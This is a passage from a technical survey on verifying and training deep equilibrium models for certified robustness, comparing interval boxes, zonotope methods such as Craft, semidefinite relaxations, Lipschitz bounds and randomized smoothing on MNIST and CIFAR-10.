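where μ⁺ is μ(W) or 0, whichever is larger. In the two-neuron example, the largest permitted α is 0.8. The guaranteed factor is then 0.6 with equal weights and about 0.35 with the better ones.

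Strong negative self-weights can slow the guaranteed rate. If one neuron has a weight of −99 on itself, α can be at most 0.01 and the factor is at least 0.99. At 0.99, reducing the distance a thousandfold takes almost 700 steps.

### Why the step has to be small

The proof compares two candidate pairs of limits. Because the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, a change in its input changes its output by θ times as much, for some θ between 0 and 1. After one averaged update, the difference in ℓᵢ is therefore

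- 1 − α + αθWᵢᵢ times the old difference in ℓᵢ, plus
- αθWᵢⱼ times the old difference in one of neuron j's limits, for every other neuron j.

If the first coefficient is not negative, the absolute values of all the coefficients, weighted by η, add up to at most 1 − α + αμ⁺. This is below 1, so the update is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point by Banach's theorem. The same bound holds for u. Doubling the number of variables does not increase the bound, because each of a neuron's two equations still contains each of that neuron's weights in W once, and the self-weights keep their signs. In the plain box equations, a negative self-weight connects two different variables, so its absolute value enters the sum.

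The first coefficient could be negative if α were larger than 1/(1 + d). A higher old limit could then produce a lower new one, and the limits could change places. For z = ReLU(−2z + x) again, with x = 1.1, a full step changes the starting values ℓ = 0, z = 0.3 and u = 0.5 to 1, 0.5 and 0.3, which reverses their order. A step with α = 1/3 from the same starting values gives 0.33, 0.37 and 0.43.

A permitted α preserves the order at every step, so the final box contains the equilibrium, by the same induction as for the plain equations.

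### The same box by rewriting a ReLU layer

For ReLU layers, a verifier can get the embedding's box from the plain equations by rewriting the layer first. If w is below 1, the equation z = ReLU(wz + s) has exactly one solution, z = ReLU(s)/(1 − w). The verifier can therefore delete neuron i's weight on itself and divide its bias and other incoming weights, including those in U, by 1 − Wᵢᵢ without changing the equilibria. In the two-neuron example, the rewritten matrix has rows (0, −0.2) and (0.6, 0).

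If all self-weights are below 1, some choice of η brings μ(W) below 1 exactly when the entrywise absolute value of the rewritten matrix has a spectral radius below 1. For ReLU layers, the matrix-measure condition therefore allows the same functions as the condition on |W|, but it allows more ways of writing them, which gives training more freedom in choosing the weights.

For tanh, removing the self-connection changes the activation function, so this equivalence does not hold.

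### Rotation still defeats the boxes

The embedding does not help when the box conditions fail because of weights between different neurons. Let W have rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). This matrix satisfies the monotone condition with m = 1, because v · Wv is 0 for every v, so a ReLU layer with these weights has exactly one equilibrium per input. Neither neuron has a weight on itself, so the embedding equations are the same as the plain ones. The two rows contribute 2η₂/η₁ and 2η₁/η₂ to the measure. Their product is 4, so the larger is at least 2 for every choice of η. The spectral radius of |W| is also 2, so both box conditions fail.

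Suppose the layer is z = ReLU(Wz + x), where x₁ lies within ε of 3 and x₂ lies within ε of −1. When x = (3, −1), the equilibrium is (1, 1), and for ε below 1 each coordinate of the equilibrium stays within 0.6ε of 1. But for every positive ε, the only valid solution of the box equations is z₁ in [0, 3 + ε] and z₂ in [0, 5 + 3ε].

This is the wrapping effect again. While both neurons are active, an averaged update with α = 0.2 rotates the displacement from the equilibrium by 27 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.89, so the ordinary solver converges. But the same update multiplies the radii of a square box by 1.2. In general this factor is 1 + α, so a smaller step does not stop the growth.

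Strong enough negative self-weights would fix this. If each neuron also had a weight of −1.5 on itself, the measure would fall to 0.5 and the embedding would have exactly one box. While both neurons stay active, that box would have radius 2ε in each coordinate, still about 4.6 times the true radius.

### A two-neuron comparison

Jafarpour and colleagues compare methods on the two-neuron matrix above. The layer is z = ReLU(Wz + Ux), where U has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), x₁ lies between 0 and 1/3, and x₂ lies between 1 and 2.

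| Bound | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.64, 1.36] | [0.79, 1.88] |
| Embedding | [0.39, 1.61] | [0.64, 2.03] |
| Plain box as printed in the paper | [0.03, 1.73] | [0, 2.10] |
| Plain box from solving the equations | [0, 2.17] | [0, 2.96] |

The plain box printed in the paper does not solve the paper's equations. Its lower limits, 0.03 and 0, give an upper limit of 2.16 for z₁, not the printed 1.73. The spectral radius of |W| is 0.68, which is less than 1, so the equations have only one solution, the wider box in the last row. The embedding's advantage in this example is therefore larger than the paper reports.

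The embedding's intervals are still 1.7 and 1.3 times as wide as the true ranges because it treats the two neurons as independent, although it handles each neuron's effect on itself exactly. The paper also computes a Lipschitz constant of 3, which only guarantees that each output stays within 1.5 of its value at the unperturbed input.

### Bounding the difference between two classes

A box around the logits loses information when two classes depend on the same neuron. Suppose z₁ lies between 1 and 2, class A has logit z₁ and class B has logit 0.9z₁. Bounding the logits separately gives at least 1 for A and at most 1.8 for B, which does not certify A. But the difference between the logits is 0.1z₁, which is at least 0.1, so A always has the larger logit.

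Jafarpour and colleagues therefore subtract the output weights of the two classes before applying the box rule. They certify a prediction if the resulting lower bound is positive against every other class. They prove that this test succeeds whenever comparing separate logit bounds does, and it can succeed when that comparison fails. Prover uses the same idea for recurrent networks.

The subtraction recovers only the precision lost in the output layer. In Müller and colleagues' two-neuron classifier from the previous section, the logits are z₁ and z₂, so no weights cancel. Both self-weights are 0.5, so the embedding returns the plain box and the prediction remains uncertified.

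### Handwritten digits

For the main experiment, Jafarpour and colleagues trained one equilibrium model with 100 neurons on MNIST for 15 epochs without a robustness penalty. They wrote the weights in a form that guarantees a measure of at most 0. With equal η, for example, they could take any matrix T and subtract the sum of the absolute values in each row from that row's diagonal entry. The table shows the time to compute bounds for all 10,000 test images, averaged over ten trials.

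| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 2.3 s |
| Embedding | 9.1 s |
| Embedding with class differences | 11.3 s |
| Plain box equations | 218.1 s |

The plain equations certified no images at any ε tested. The embedding certified more images than the Lipschitz bound did, and bounding class differences let it certify still more. The paper shows the certified shares only as curves.

The test strongly favours the embedding. A measure of at most 0 forces each neuron's weight on itself to be negative enough to offset all its other incoming weights, and the plain equations handle such self-weights badly. The condition also does not guarantee that the plain equations have a single solution, which may explain the long running time. Rewriting the ReLU layer without self-connections would have given the plain equations the same boxes as the embedding, so their failure here does not show that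 IBP is useless for this network.

Jafarpour and colleagues also attacked the model with two gradient-based methods. The share of images that survived the attacks was well above the certified share, especially for larger perturbations. Some of the images that survived but were not certified may be vulnerable to stronger attacks, and others may be safe but have bounds that are too loose to certify them.

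### Smaller boxes through training

Davydov and colleagues closed most of this gap by training the network with the embedding. They call the ideal bound a tight inclusion function. For any input box, it returns the smallest box containing the outputs, whose limits are the exact minimum and maximum of each output coordinate.

They prove that the width of the tight box is at most the local Lipschitz constant times the width of the input box. This holds because each output reaches its maximum and minimum at two points of the input box, which are no farther apart than the width of that box. Computing the tight box exactly is generally intractable, and the embedding estimates it.

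The training loss combines the ordinary loss with a loss on the lower bounds for class differences. Davydov and colleagues trained normally for ten epochs, then raised ε from 0 to 0.1 and the weight of the second loss from 0 to 0.75 over the next ten. They trained for twenty more epochs at the full values. They kept the matrix measure at or below 0 throughout.

They trained five equilibrium models with 100 neurons this way, and five small feedforward networks with IBP for comparison. Each model had about 90,000 parameters. At ε = 0.1, the equilibrium models averaged 83.13% certified accuracy and the feedforward networks averaged 79.26%.

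The equilibrium models' accuracy under attack was 85.84%, less than three points above their certified accuracy. Equilibrium models with only ordinary training fell to 8.04% under the same attack. The first models' training thus improved their actual resistance to attack, and the bounds left little uncertainty about how robust they were.

The advantage over feedforward networks is less certain, because the comparison covers one dataset and one small feedforward design. Both results are also weak by the standards of IBP training. The certified accuracy of 83.13% is equivalent to a certified error of 16.87%, while Gowal and colleagues reached an error of 8.05% with larger convolutional networks at ε = 0.3, a perturbation three times as large.

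### Extra coordinates and other extensions

Embeddings like this one come from control theory. Xie and Alanwar cite work in that field that finds invariant sets from an embedding's equilibria and periodic orbits. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) tracks the lower and upper limits of a controlled system as a single trajectory in a larger space. It uses verifiers such as CROWN to bound the neural controller.

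*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) also reduces wrapping, by adding linear combinations of the state variables as extra coordinates and bounding them too. On each face of the resulting higher-dimensional box, it uses the relations between the coordinates to tighten the other bounds before calculating how that face moves. The paper applies this to dynamical systems, but the idea could also help an equilibrium layer.

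In the rotating counterexample, adding limits on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ would cut the corners off the square and leave an octagon. Suppose each face of the octagon is a distance R from its centre at (1, 1). On the face where z₁ = 1 + R, the other neuron can differ from 1 by only 0.41R, compared with R on the square. The weight of −2 can therefore push z₁ outwards at a speed of at most 0.83R, while the term −z pulls it back at speed R. On the square, the push can reach 2R and exceed the pull.

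With the input perturbation included, an octagon with R = 8.3ε contains every equilibrium for ε up to 0.05. The octagon is still much wider than the true range of 0.6ε in each direction, but unlike the box, it shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0. More neurons would require more combinations, and choosing useful ones could be difficult.

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) widens the class of equilibrium layers instead. It requires positive numbers dᵢ such that, for every nonzero vector v, the sum of dᵢvᵢ(Wv)ᵢ is smaller than the sum of dᵢvᵢ². With all dᵢ equal, this is the monotone condition. Every W with a matrix measure below 1 also satisfies it for some choice of dᵢ, as does the rotating counterexample. The paper also proves that when feedforward networks compute W and the bias from the input, the equilibrium still changes, near any given input, by at most a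 constant multiple of the change in the input. However, this condition alone does not guarantee that the box equations can be solved.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* takes the separation of increasing and decreasing effects further. This 2026 paper writes a whole network as f₊ − f₋, where neither part ever decreases when an input coordinate rises. If the inputs lie between a lower corner a and an upper corner b, the outputs lie between

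f₊(a) − f₋(b) and f₊(b) − f₋(a).

A verifier only has to evaluate both parts at the two corners, without passing boxes through the layers, but the bounds can still be loose. If an output rises by 1 and then falls by 1 as a single input increases, f₊ must rise by at least 1 while the output rises, and f₋ must rise by at least 1 while it falls. Whatever decomposition the network uses, the interval is at least 2 wide, twice the true range.

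## Verifying equilibrium models with other sets, Lipschitz bounds and random smoothing

All the boxes for equilibrium layers treat neurons as independent, so they can be useless even when a layer has a stable output for every input. Four other approaches, developed mainly between 2021 and 2024, don't depend on the box equations. The first passes a more flexible set through the solver. The second turns the equilibrium equation into a convex optimisation problem, and the third limits how fast the output can change. The fourth adds random noise to the input many times and counts the predictions. It gives only a statistical guarantee, but it works for much larger models.

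### A set that fits inside itself

A standard program analyser merges the values from every pass of a loop into one set, since the loop might stop after any of them. An equilibrium layer returns only the final value, so Müller and colleagues' program, Craft, replaces the old set at each solver step instead of merging it with the new one. Craft works with solvers that provably converge to a single solution. In one example, a loop computes the square roots of inputs between 16 and 25, which lie between 4 and 5. Craft returns [3.887, 5.104], while merging gives no finite upper limit.

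Craft needs a stopping test, because a set from an early step may not contain the equilibria. Let S be a set of solver states, and let S′ be a computed set that contains every result of one solver step from S, for every allowed input. If S′ lies inside S, then S′ contains the equilibrium for every allowed input.

This works because, for any fixed input, the ordinary solver stays in S′ if it starts there. Every point of S′ is also in S, and a step from any point of S lands in S′. The solver converges to the equilibrium and S′ includes its boundary, so the equilibrium is in S′. One step from S to a set S′ inside it is therefore enough, and the sets don't have to converge first.

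The first contained set is often loose, so Craft tightens it with further solver steps. A solver step doesn't move an equilibrium, so if one set contains all the equilibria, the next computed set does too, even if it extends beyond the previous one. On a network with 87 neurons, Craft certified 30 of 100 images of handwritten digits this way. When Müller and colleagues also required the final set to lie inside the one before it, Craft certified none.

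Craft uses Peaceman–Rachford splitting to find a contained set, then often tightens it with the simpler solver that moves a fraction α of the way at each step. Any α between 0 and 1 gives the same equilibria, even if the solver would not converge with it, so Craft can search for the α that gives the tightest bounds.

The search for a contained set starts from the equilibrium of the unperturbed input. Craft enlarges its sets during this search because a looser set shrinks more easily at the next step. Without the enlargement, it found a contained set for only 50 of the 100 images and certified 9 images.

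### Checking containment quickly

Checking exactly whether one zonotope contains another is intractable in high dimensions. Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the outer set. With p hidden coordinates, it consists of all points

a + Av + w,

where a is the centre, A is an invertible p × p matrix, each entry of v lies between −1 and 1, and each wᵢ lies between −bᵢ and bᵢ. The columns of A are the generators, and w is an additional box.

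Suppose that two sets have the same centre and no additional box. The outer one has generators (2, 2) and (1, −1), and the inner one has generators (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each inner generator is a unique combination of the outer ones:

- (1, 1) is 0.5 times (2, 2).
- (0.5, 0) is 0.125 times (2, 2) plus 0.25 times (1, −1).
- (0, 0.5) is 0.125 times (2, 2) minus 0.25 times (1, −1).

Together, the inner generators use at most 0.75 of (2, 2) and 0.5 of (1, −1) in absolute value. Neither total exceeds 1, so the outer set contains the inner one. In general, the check computes |A⁻¹A′|, where the columns of A′ are the inner generators, and requires every row to sum to at most 1. If the centres differ or the inner box is larger, the check treats the excess as extra generators. It may then miss a true containment, but it never reports a false one. Its computation grows as p³, compared with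 about p⁶ for an earlier approximate check.

To keep A invertible, Craft regularly replaces all the accumulated generators with p new ones. It takes their directions from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the old generators extend furthest. This step resembles Lohner's method, but Craft can keep the additional box.

The table shows results for the first 100 test images of each dataset, where every pixel value could change by up to ε.

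| Model | ε | Correct | Survived attack | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 40 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 s |
| Digits, 87 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 s |
| Digits, 200 neurons | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 200 neurons | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s |

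The bounds were much tighter for the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, Craft certified 29 of the 32 images that survived the attack. When Müller and colleagues removed the generators and kept only the box, the iteration on the 87-neuron network still found a contained set for every image, but it certified none.

Craft also certified whole regions of inputs for a model that recommends manoeuvres to avoid aircraft collisions. It split the input space into smaller pieces and, for pieces covering 82.8% of the relevant region, proved that the recommendation is constant within each piece.

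All these certificates apply to the exact equilibrium, but a real solver stops slightly short of it. For the square-root loop, Müller and colleagues also account for this error by widening the final interval according to the stopping tolerance.

### Semidefinite certificates

Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, start from the fact that z = ReLU(v) is equivalent to three conditions:

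z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0.

With v = Wz + Ux + b, an equilibrium layer can be written as a system of quadratic equations and inequalities in x and z. Certifying a prediction requires finding the largest lead any other class can gain over the correct one. This problem is generally intractable because it involves products such as zᵢzⱼ.

Chen and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and arrange these variables in a matrix. If the variables are true products, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the relaxed problem keeps only this requirement. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve. Its maximum is never below the true maximum, so the prediction is certified if the program's maximum is negative for every other class.

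For the neuron z = ReLU(−2z + x), with x between 1 and 1.3, this relaxation gives exact limits on z, unlike the plain box equations. It replaces z², x² and xz with the variables Z, X and Y, so the equation z(3z − x) = 0 becomes Y = 3Z. The eigenvalue requirement implies z² ≤ Z and Y² ≤ XZ, so 9Z ≤ X and z ≤ √X/3. The limits on x keep X at or below 1.69, which gives z ≤ 0.433. Since x is at least 1, the inequality z ≥ −2z + x gives z ≥ 1/3. With more neurons, the relaxation usually loses some precision.

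Chen and colleagues built three versions of their verification method for a monDEQ with 87 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. The direct version bounds how far each other class's score can exceed the correct class's score, which requires solving up to nine optimization problems and takes about 1,350 seconds per image. The ellipsoid version takes about 500 seconds to find a small ellipsoid that contains all possible logits. The Lipschitz version takes about 1,500 seconds to compute a single bound that covers all the images.

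They considered perturbations that change each pixel by up to ε and perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most ε. The table gives percentages of the first 100 test images.

| Allowed change | Direct | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Each pixel 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 24% | 99% |
| Each pixel 0.05 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Each pixel 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

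Chen and colleagues conclude that monDEQs are much more robust to changes of limited length than to pixelwise changes. But both limits are 0.1, which allows much larger changes in the pixelwise case. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a change of length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is 28 times the other limit.

Müller and colleagues ran the direct version and Craft on the same 87-neuron network, with the same images and pixelwise limits, so these results are directly comparable.

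| ε | Certified by semidefinite programs | Certified by Craft | Time, semidefinite | Time, Craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 | 99 | 1,388 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 92 | 98 | 1,187 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 24 | 30 | 600 s | 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 5 | 5 | 388 s | 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 214 s | 9.8 s |

Craft certified at least as many images at every ε and was between 22 and about 1,000 times as fast, though it ran on a graphics processor, which may explain part of the speedup. The matrix in the semidefinite program has one row for each pixel and neuron, plus one more, and the solver Chen and colleagues used can only handle matrices with fewer than about 5,000 rows.

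### A Lipschitz bound from monotonicity

A Lipschitz bound needs no separate optimisation for each image. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, found one for monDEQs that, unlike many bounds for deep networks, does not weaken with depth.

The derivation extends the proof that a monDEQ has only one equilibrium. Suppose two inputs differ by Δx and their equilibria by Δz. The inputs to σ then differ by WΔz + UΔx. Since the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1,

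|Δz|² ≤ Δz · (WΔz + UΔx) ≤ (1 − m)|Δz|² + ‖U‖ |Δz| |Δx|,

where m is the constant in the monotone condition and ‖U‖ is the spectral norm of U. Subtracting (1 − m)|Δz|² and dividing by m|Δz| gives

|Δz| ≤ (‖U‖/m)|Δx|.

If the logits are Gz + c, they change by at most L|Δx|, with L = ‖G‖‖U‖/m. The difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 · L|Δx|. The predicted class therefore stays the same if |Δx| is less than the original gap between the two largest logits, divided by √2 · L.

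For the neuron with weight −2, m is 3 and the bound is 1/3, the exact slope. The bound also works for the previous section's rotating layer, where the rotation makes the box equations fail. In that layer, m and ‖U‖ are both 1, so changing each input by up to ε moves the equilibrium by at most √2 · ε, or about 1.41ε. Unlike the box, this bound shrinks to zero with ε.

Pixelwise changes are less favourable because their length grows with the number of pixels. On the 87-neuron network, the Lipschitz version of Chen and colleagues caps the change in any logit at 109 per unit of pixelwise change, compared with the 824 they obtain from the formula of Pabbaraju and colleagues. However, that formula also caps the Euclidean change in the logits at 4.80 times the length of the input change. Multiplying 4.80 by 28 gives a valid pixelwise cap of 134, so most of the apparent improvement comes from how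 Chen and colleagues converted the older bound.

### Choosing the Lipschitz bound before training

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose a bound γ in advance. Their condition uses a diagonal matrix D with one positive number for each neuron. Every eigenvalue of

2D − DW − WᵀD − (GᵀG + DUUᵀD)/γ

must be positive. The first three terms express the weighted monotone condition from the end of the previous section, and the rest limits the combined effect of the input and output weights.

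To prove the bound, let Δy = GΔz be the change in the logits. The condition implies

2Δz · D(Δz − WΔz) ≥ (|Δy|² + |UᵀDΔz|²)/γ.

Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, the left side is at most 2Δz · DUΔx, which is at most |UᵀDΔz|²/γ + γ|Δx|². The terms in UᵀDΔz cancel, leaving |Δy| ≤ γ|Δx|.

Revay and colleagues express W in terms of freely chosen matrices so that it always meets the condition, which lets ordinary training methods work without constraints. With γ = 5, an epoch took 14.8 seconds, compared with 14.4 for a monDEQ. The table gives their results on handwritten digits. Its last column is the largest slope they found by attacking the network, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

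| Model | Test error | Guaranteed bound | Largest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model without constraints | 2.08% | None | 239 |
| monDEQ | 2.04% | Not reported | 7.75 |
| γ = 5 | 1.81% | 5 | 2.91 |
| γ = 1 | 2.36% | 1 | 0.865 |
| γ = 0.2 | 7.41% | 0.2 | 0.184 |

The bounds for γ = 1 and γ = 0.2 are at most 16% above the largest slope found. For a convolutional network that reads house numbers, the bound was 2 but the largest slope found was 0.8. A tight global bound can still give poor certificates, since it applies the network's steepest slope to every image. Revay and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy.

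Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used this design to compute certified accuracy in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*. They showed how to rewrite monDEQs and several feedforward designs as equilibrium networks of this type without weakening the guaranteed bound, so training an equilibrium network can start from a trained feedforward network.

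The initial weights mattered far more than the equilibrium structure. On CIFAR-10, an equilibrium network trained from random weights had a certified accuracy of 36.1% against changes of length 36/255, or about 0.14. A feedforward network reached 55.5%. Rewriting that network as an equilibrium network and training it for 40 more epochs raised the figure to 56.2%, though the extra training may explain part of this gain.

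Havens and colleagues could not easily scale this method up, because rewriting a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel can require a kernel as large as the whole image.

Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, control the Lipschitz constant of a single update to guarantee that the solver converges. They do this to speed up computation, but this kind of control could also support a certificate. If one update multiplies differences in the hidden state by at most k, with k below 1, and adds at most B per unit of input change, then the equilibrium changes by at most B/(1 − k) per unit of input change. The same bound holds after any number of updates from a fixed starting state, so it would also cover a looped network that stops before it converges.

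### Random smoothing with reused solutions

Random smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that the original model would predict most often. If that label has probability at least p, above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every input change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

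The method needs only the model's predicted labels, so it applies to any classifier, including a looped network that never reaches an equilibrium. In practice, p must be estimated from samples. Gao and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and set the probability of a false certificate at 0.1%. With σ = 0.5, these settings limit the certified radius to about 1.6, even if all 10,000 predictions agree.

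An equilibrium model must solve its equation again for every noisy copy of the input. Gao and colleagues tested a multiscale DEQ, which processes an image at several resolutions at once. One CIFAR-10 image took 12.89 seconds with 30 solver steps per copy. One ImageNet image took 88.33 seconds with 14 steps of a solver that needs more computation.

The noisy copies are similar, so their equilibria are often close together. Gao and colleagues therefore start each solver run from the solution for an earlier copy instead of from zero, and one to three steps are then usually enough. However, this makes the predictions dependent on one another, while the usual statistics require independent predictions. For example, if the solver took no steps after the first run, all 10,000 predictions would be the same.

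They correct for this by re-solving a random subset of the copies from zero with the full number of steps. Comparing the two sets of results gives an upper limit on the share of the winning label's votes that a full solution would change, and they discard that share. With high probability, the remaining votes are no more than independent full solutions would have given that label, so the usual formula is safe to use again.

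For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,500 of 10,000 copies receive the winning label. If the comparison shows that at most 2% of those votes would change, 9,310 remain. The certified radius is then 0.71, compared with about 0.79 for fully independent predictions.

The table gives certified accuracy for changes of Euclidean length up to the stated radius. The noise level is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet.

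| Dataset and solver | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 steps from zero | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.89 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 steps from zero | 50% | 32% | 15% | 2.59 s |
| CIFAR-10, 3 steps from an earlier solution | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step from an earlier solution | 63% | 45% | 22% | 1.79 s |
| ImageNet, 14 steps from zero | 45% | 39% | 33% | 88.33 s |
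| ImageNet, 3 steps from an earlier solution | 44% | 39% | 33% | 27.48 s |

On CIFAR-10, three steps starting from an earlier solution took about as long as five steps starting from zero but certified far more images. With the same noise, a 110-layer feedforward network reached 65%, 41% and 23% at the three radii, so the equilibrium model was about as robust.

At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, smoothing certified 23% of images, while the best equilibrium network of Havens and colleagues reached 12.3% with a Lipschitz certificate. Both results use the same norm, but the models and guarantees differ. The Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty for the network as it runs. The smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong and applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many solver runs for each ordinary prediction.

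A certificate for Euclidean length also covers some pixelwise changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives a length of about 0.43. Smoothing certified 45% of images at radius 0.5, so it also certified at least 45% against these changes. Craft certified 29 of 100 images for its convolutional network at the same pixelwise limit. Smoothing's higher percentage does not show that it is the tighter verifier, because the networks differ and Gao and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

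### Why attacks can overstate robustness

Several of these comparisons use the share of images that survive an attack as an upper limit on the share that is truly robust. A weaker attack gives a looser limit. On the 87-neuron digit network, 82 of 100 images survived the attack by Chen and colleagues at ε = 0.05, and 75 survived the one by Müller and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, the counts were 15 and 8.

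Gradient-based attacks may also use the wrong gradient when an equilibrium model has no convergence guarantee. The usual formula for a DEQ computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input by solving a separate linear equation at the final state, and it ignores the steps the solver took to get there. If the final state is not a true equilibrium, this gradient can be wrong for the output that the program actually returns.

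Suppose z₁ starts at 0 and each solver step replaces it with 0.9z₁ + x, a second neuron stores x, and the correct class leads by z₁ − 5x plus a constant. At equilibrium z₁ is 10x, so the lead rises by 5 per unit of x. If the solver stops after four steps, z₁ is only 3.44x and the lead falls by 1.56 per unit. An attacker who uses the equilibrium formula would lower x to reduce the lead, but this would increase the lead of the solver that stops after four steps.

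Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found signs of this problem in DEQs they had trained against attacks on CIFAR-10. Some needed more solver steps to reach equilibrium, and others no longer reached it. Under a standard attack, predictions from intermediate solver states were more robust than those from the final state. Stopping the solver early could therefore look like a good defence only because the attack targeted the wrong state.

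Yang and colleagues designed attacks that also use the intermediate states. One method updates a gradient estimate alongside each solver step, and the other takes several small update steps from an intermediate state and differentiates through them. An attack can then follow the gradient at one early state or average the gradients from many. Under these stronger attacks, the DEQs were still about as robust as ordinary deep networks of similar size, or more so.

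## Training equilibrium models for certified accuracy

Ordinary training can leave an equilibrium model with few robust predictions for a verifier to certify. IBP-MonDEQ and CerDEQ, the two 2022 designs whose weights guarantee a single box, therefore include the box in the training loss. On small colour photographs, CerDEQ slightly outperformed comparable feedforward networks of its time, but it is unclear whether the equilibrium was the reason. Feedforward networks have since overtaken it.

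### From a box to a loss

For each training image, the program solves for both the equilibrium and the box in every layer. Each box is the input to the next layer, and the last box gives lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each of the other classes.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on these leads. Melis and colleagues write it as

log(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over all other classes).

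The cross-entropy loss rises whenever the correct class's lead over another class shrinks. Replacing every lead with its lower limit therefore gives an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs, the box loss. Suppose the correct class leads two others by 2 and 1, and the lower limits on those leads are 1 and −0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.41 and the box loss is 1.10.

Li and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the two losses, with 80% of the weight on the box loss. They also borrow two penalties from Fast-IBP, a 2021 method for training feedforward networks. One discourages boxes that widen from layer to layer, and the other discourages inactive neurons.

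They raise ε gradually because starting with the full perturbation would produce very wide boxes. Training could then narrow the boxes by switching neurons off, which also removes information the network needs. In the 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, ε rises from 0 to 8/255 over 90 epochs, and the two penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target. The 70-epoch runs begin with two epochs without perturbations and use a 40-epoch ramp. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses such a ramp to train a feedforward network with CROWN-IBP, with ε reaching 8/255 after the first 100 of 200 epochs.

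### Gradients through the box

Training also needs to know how the settled box responds to a change in the weights. Let s hold all the lower and upper limits of a layer. The box equations then read

s = σ(Cs + d),

where C is the matrix built from W⁺ and W⁻, and d holds the limits of Ux + b. A small change in a weight has a direct effect g on Cs + d while s stays fixed. It also has an indirect effect, because the limits feed back into their own equations. If D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, the total change in s is

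Δs = (I − DC)⁻¹Dg.

The inverse exists because CerDEQ keeps the spectral norm of C below 1. Solving one linear equation per layer gives the gradient of the loss without computing the inverse.

For example, the upper limit u = ReLU(wu + 1) is 2 when w = 0.5. Raising w by a tiny amount δ adds 2δ to u directly, and feedback through u doubles this to 4δ. A method that needs less computation takes a few more update steps from the solution and differentiates only through those. One step gives a change of 2δ, two give 3δ and three give 3.5δ.

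CerDEQ uses a damped version of this shortcut, called the phantom gradient. Li and colleagues compared it with solving the gradient equation by Anderson's method over 70 epochs of training. The phantom gradient gave a lower certified error (67.21% against 67.53%) but a higher standard error, which is the share of unperturbed images misclassified (53.43% against 52.84%). These differences of a few tenths of a point matter when the gains over other networks are also small.

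### Results on CIFAR-10

Wei and Kolter report that IBP-MonDEQ's certified robustness against pixelwise changes is comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. Li and colleagues give its certified error on CIFAR-10 as 66.87% after 280 epochs.

The paper's model has two convolutional equilibrium layers and one fully connected one, with as many learnable parameters as the main baseline, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN). The other baselines are WideResNet and ResNeXt, two deeper designs that do well in ordinary training. All three baselines used Fast-IBP. The table gives average error rates over five runs at ε = 8/255, with the spread between runs after the ±.

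| Model | Standard error, 70 epochs | Certified error, 70 epochs | Standard error, 200 epochs | Certified error, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CNN | 56.64 ± 0.48% | 68.81 ± 0.24% | 51.72 ± 0.40% | 65.58 ± 0.24% |
| WideResNet | 56.74 ± 0.40% | 68.79 ± 0.29% | 51.95 ± 0.32% | 65.91 ± 0.14% |
| ResNeXt | 59.33 ± 0.40% | 70.62 ± 0.59% | 53.68 ± 0.33% | 66.91 ± 0.40% |
| CerDEQ | 53.43 ± 0.33% | 67.21 ± 0.12% | 50.34 ± 0.33% | 64.98 ± 0.26% |

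CerDEQ had the lowest errors in every column. Its certified error was 1.6 points below the CNN's after 70 epochs and 0.6 points below after 200, which suggests that CerDEQ learns faster.

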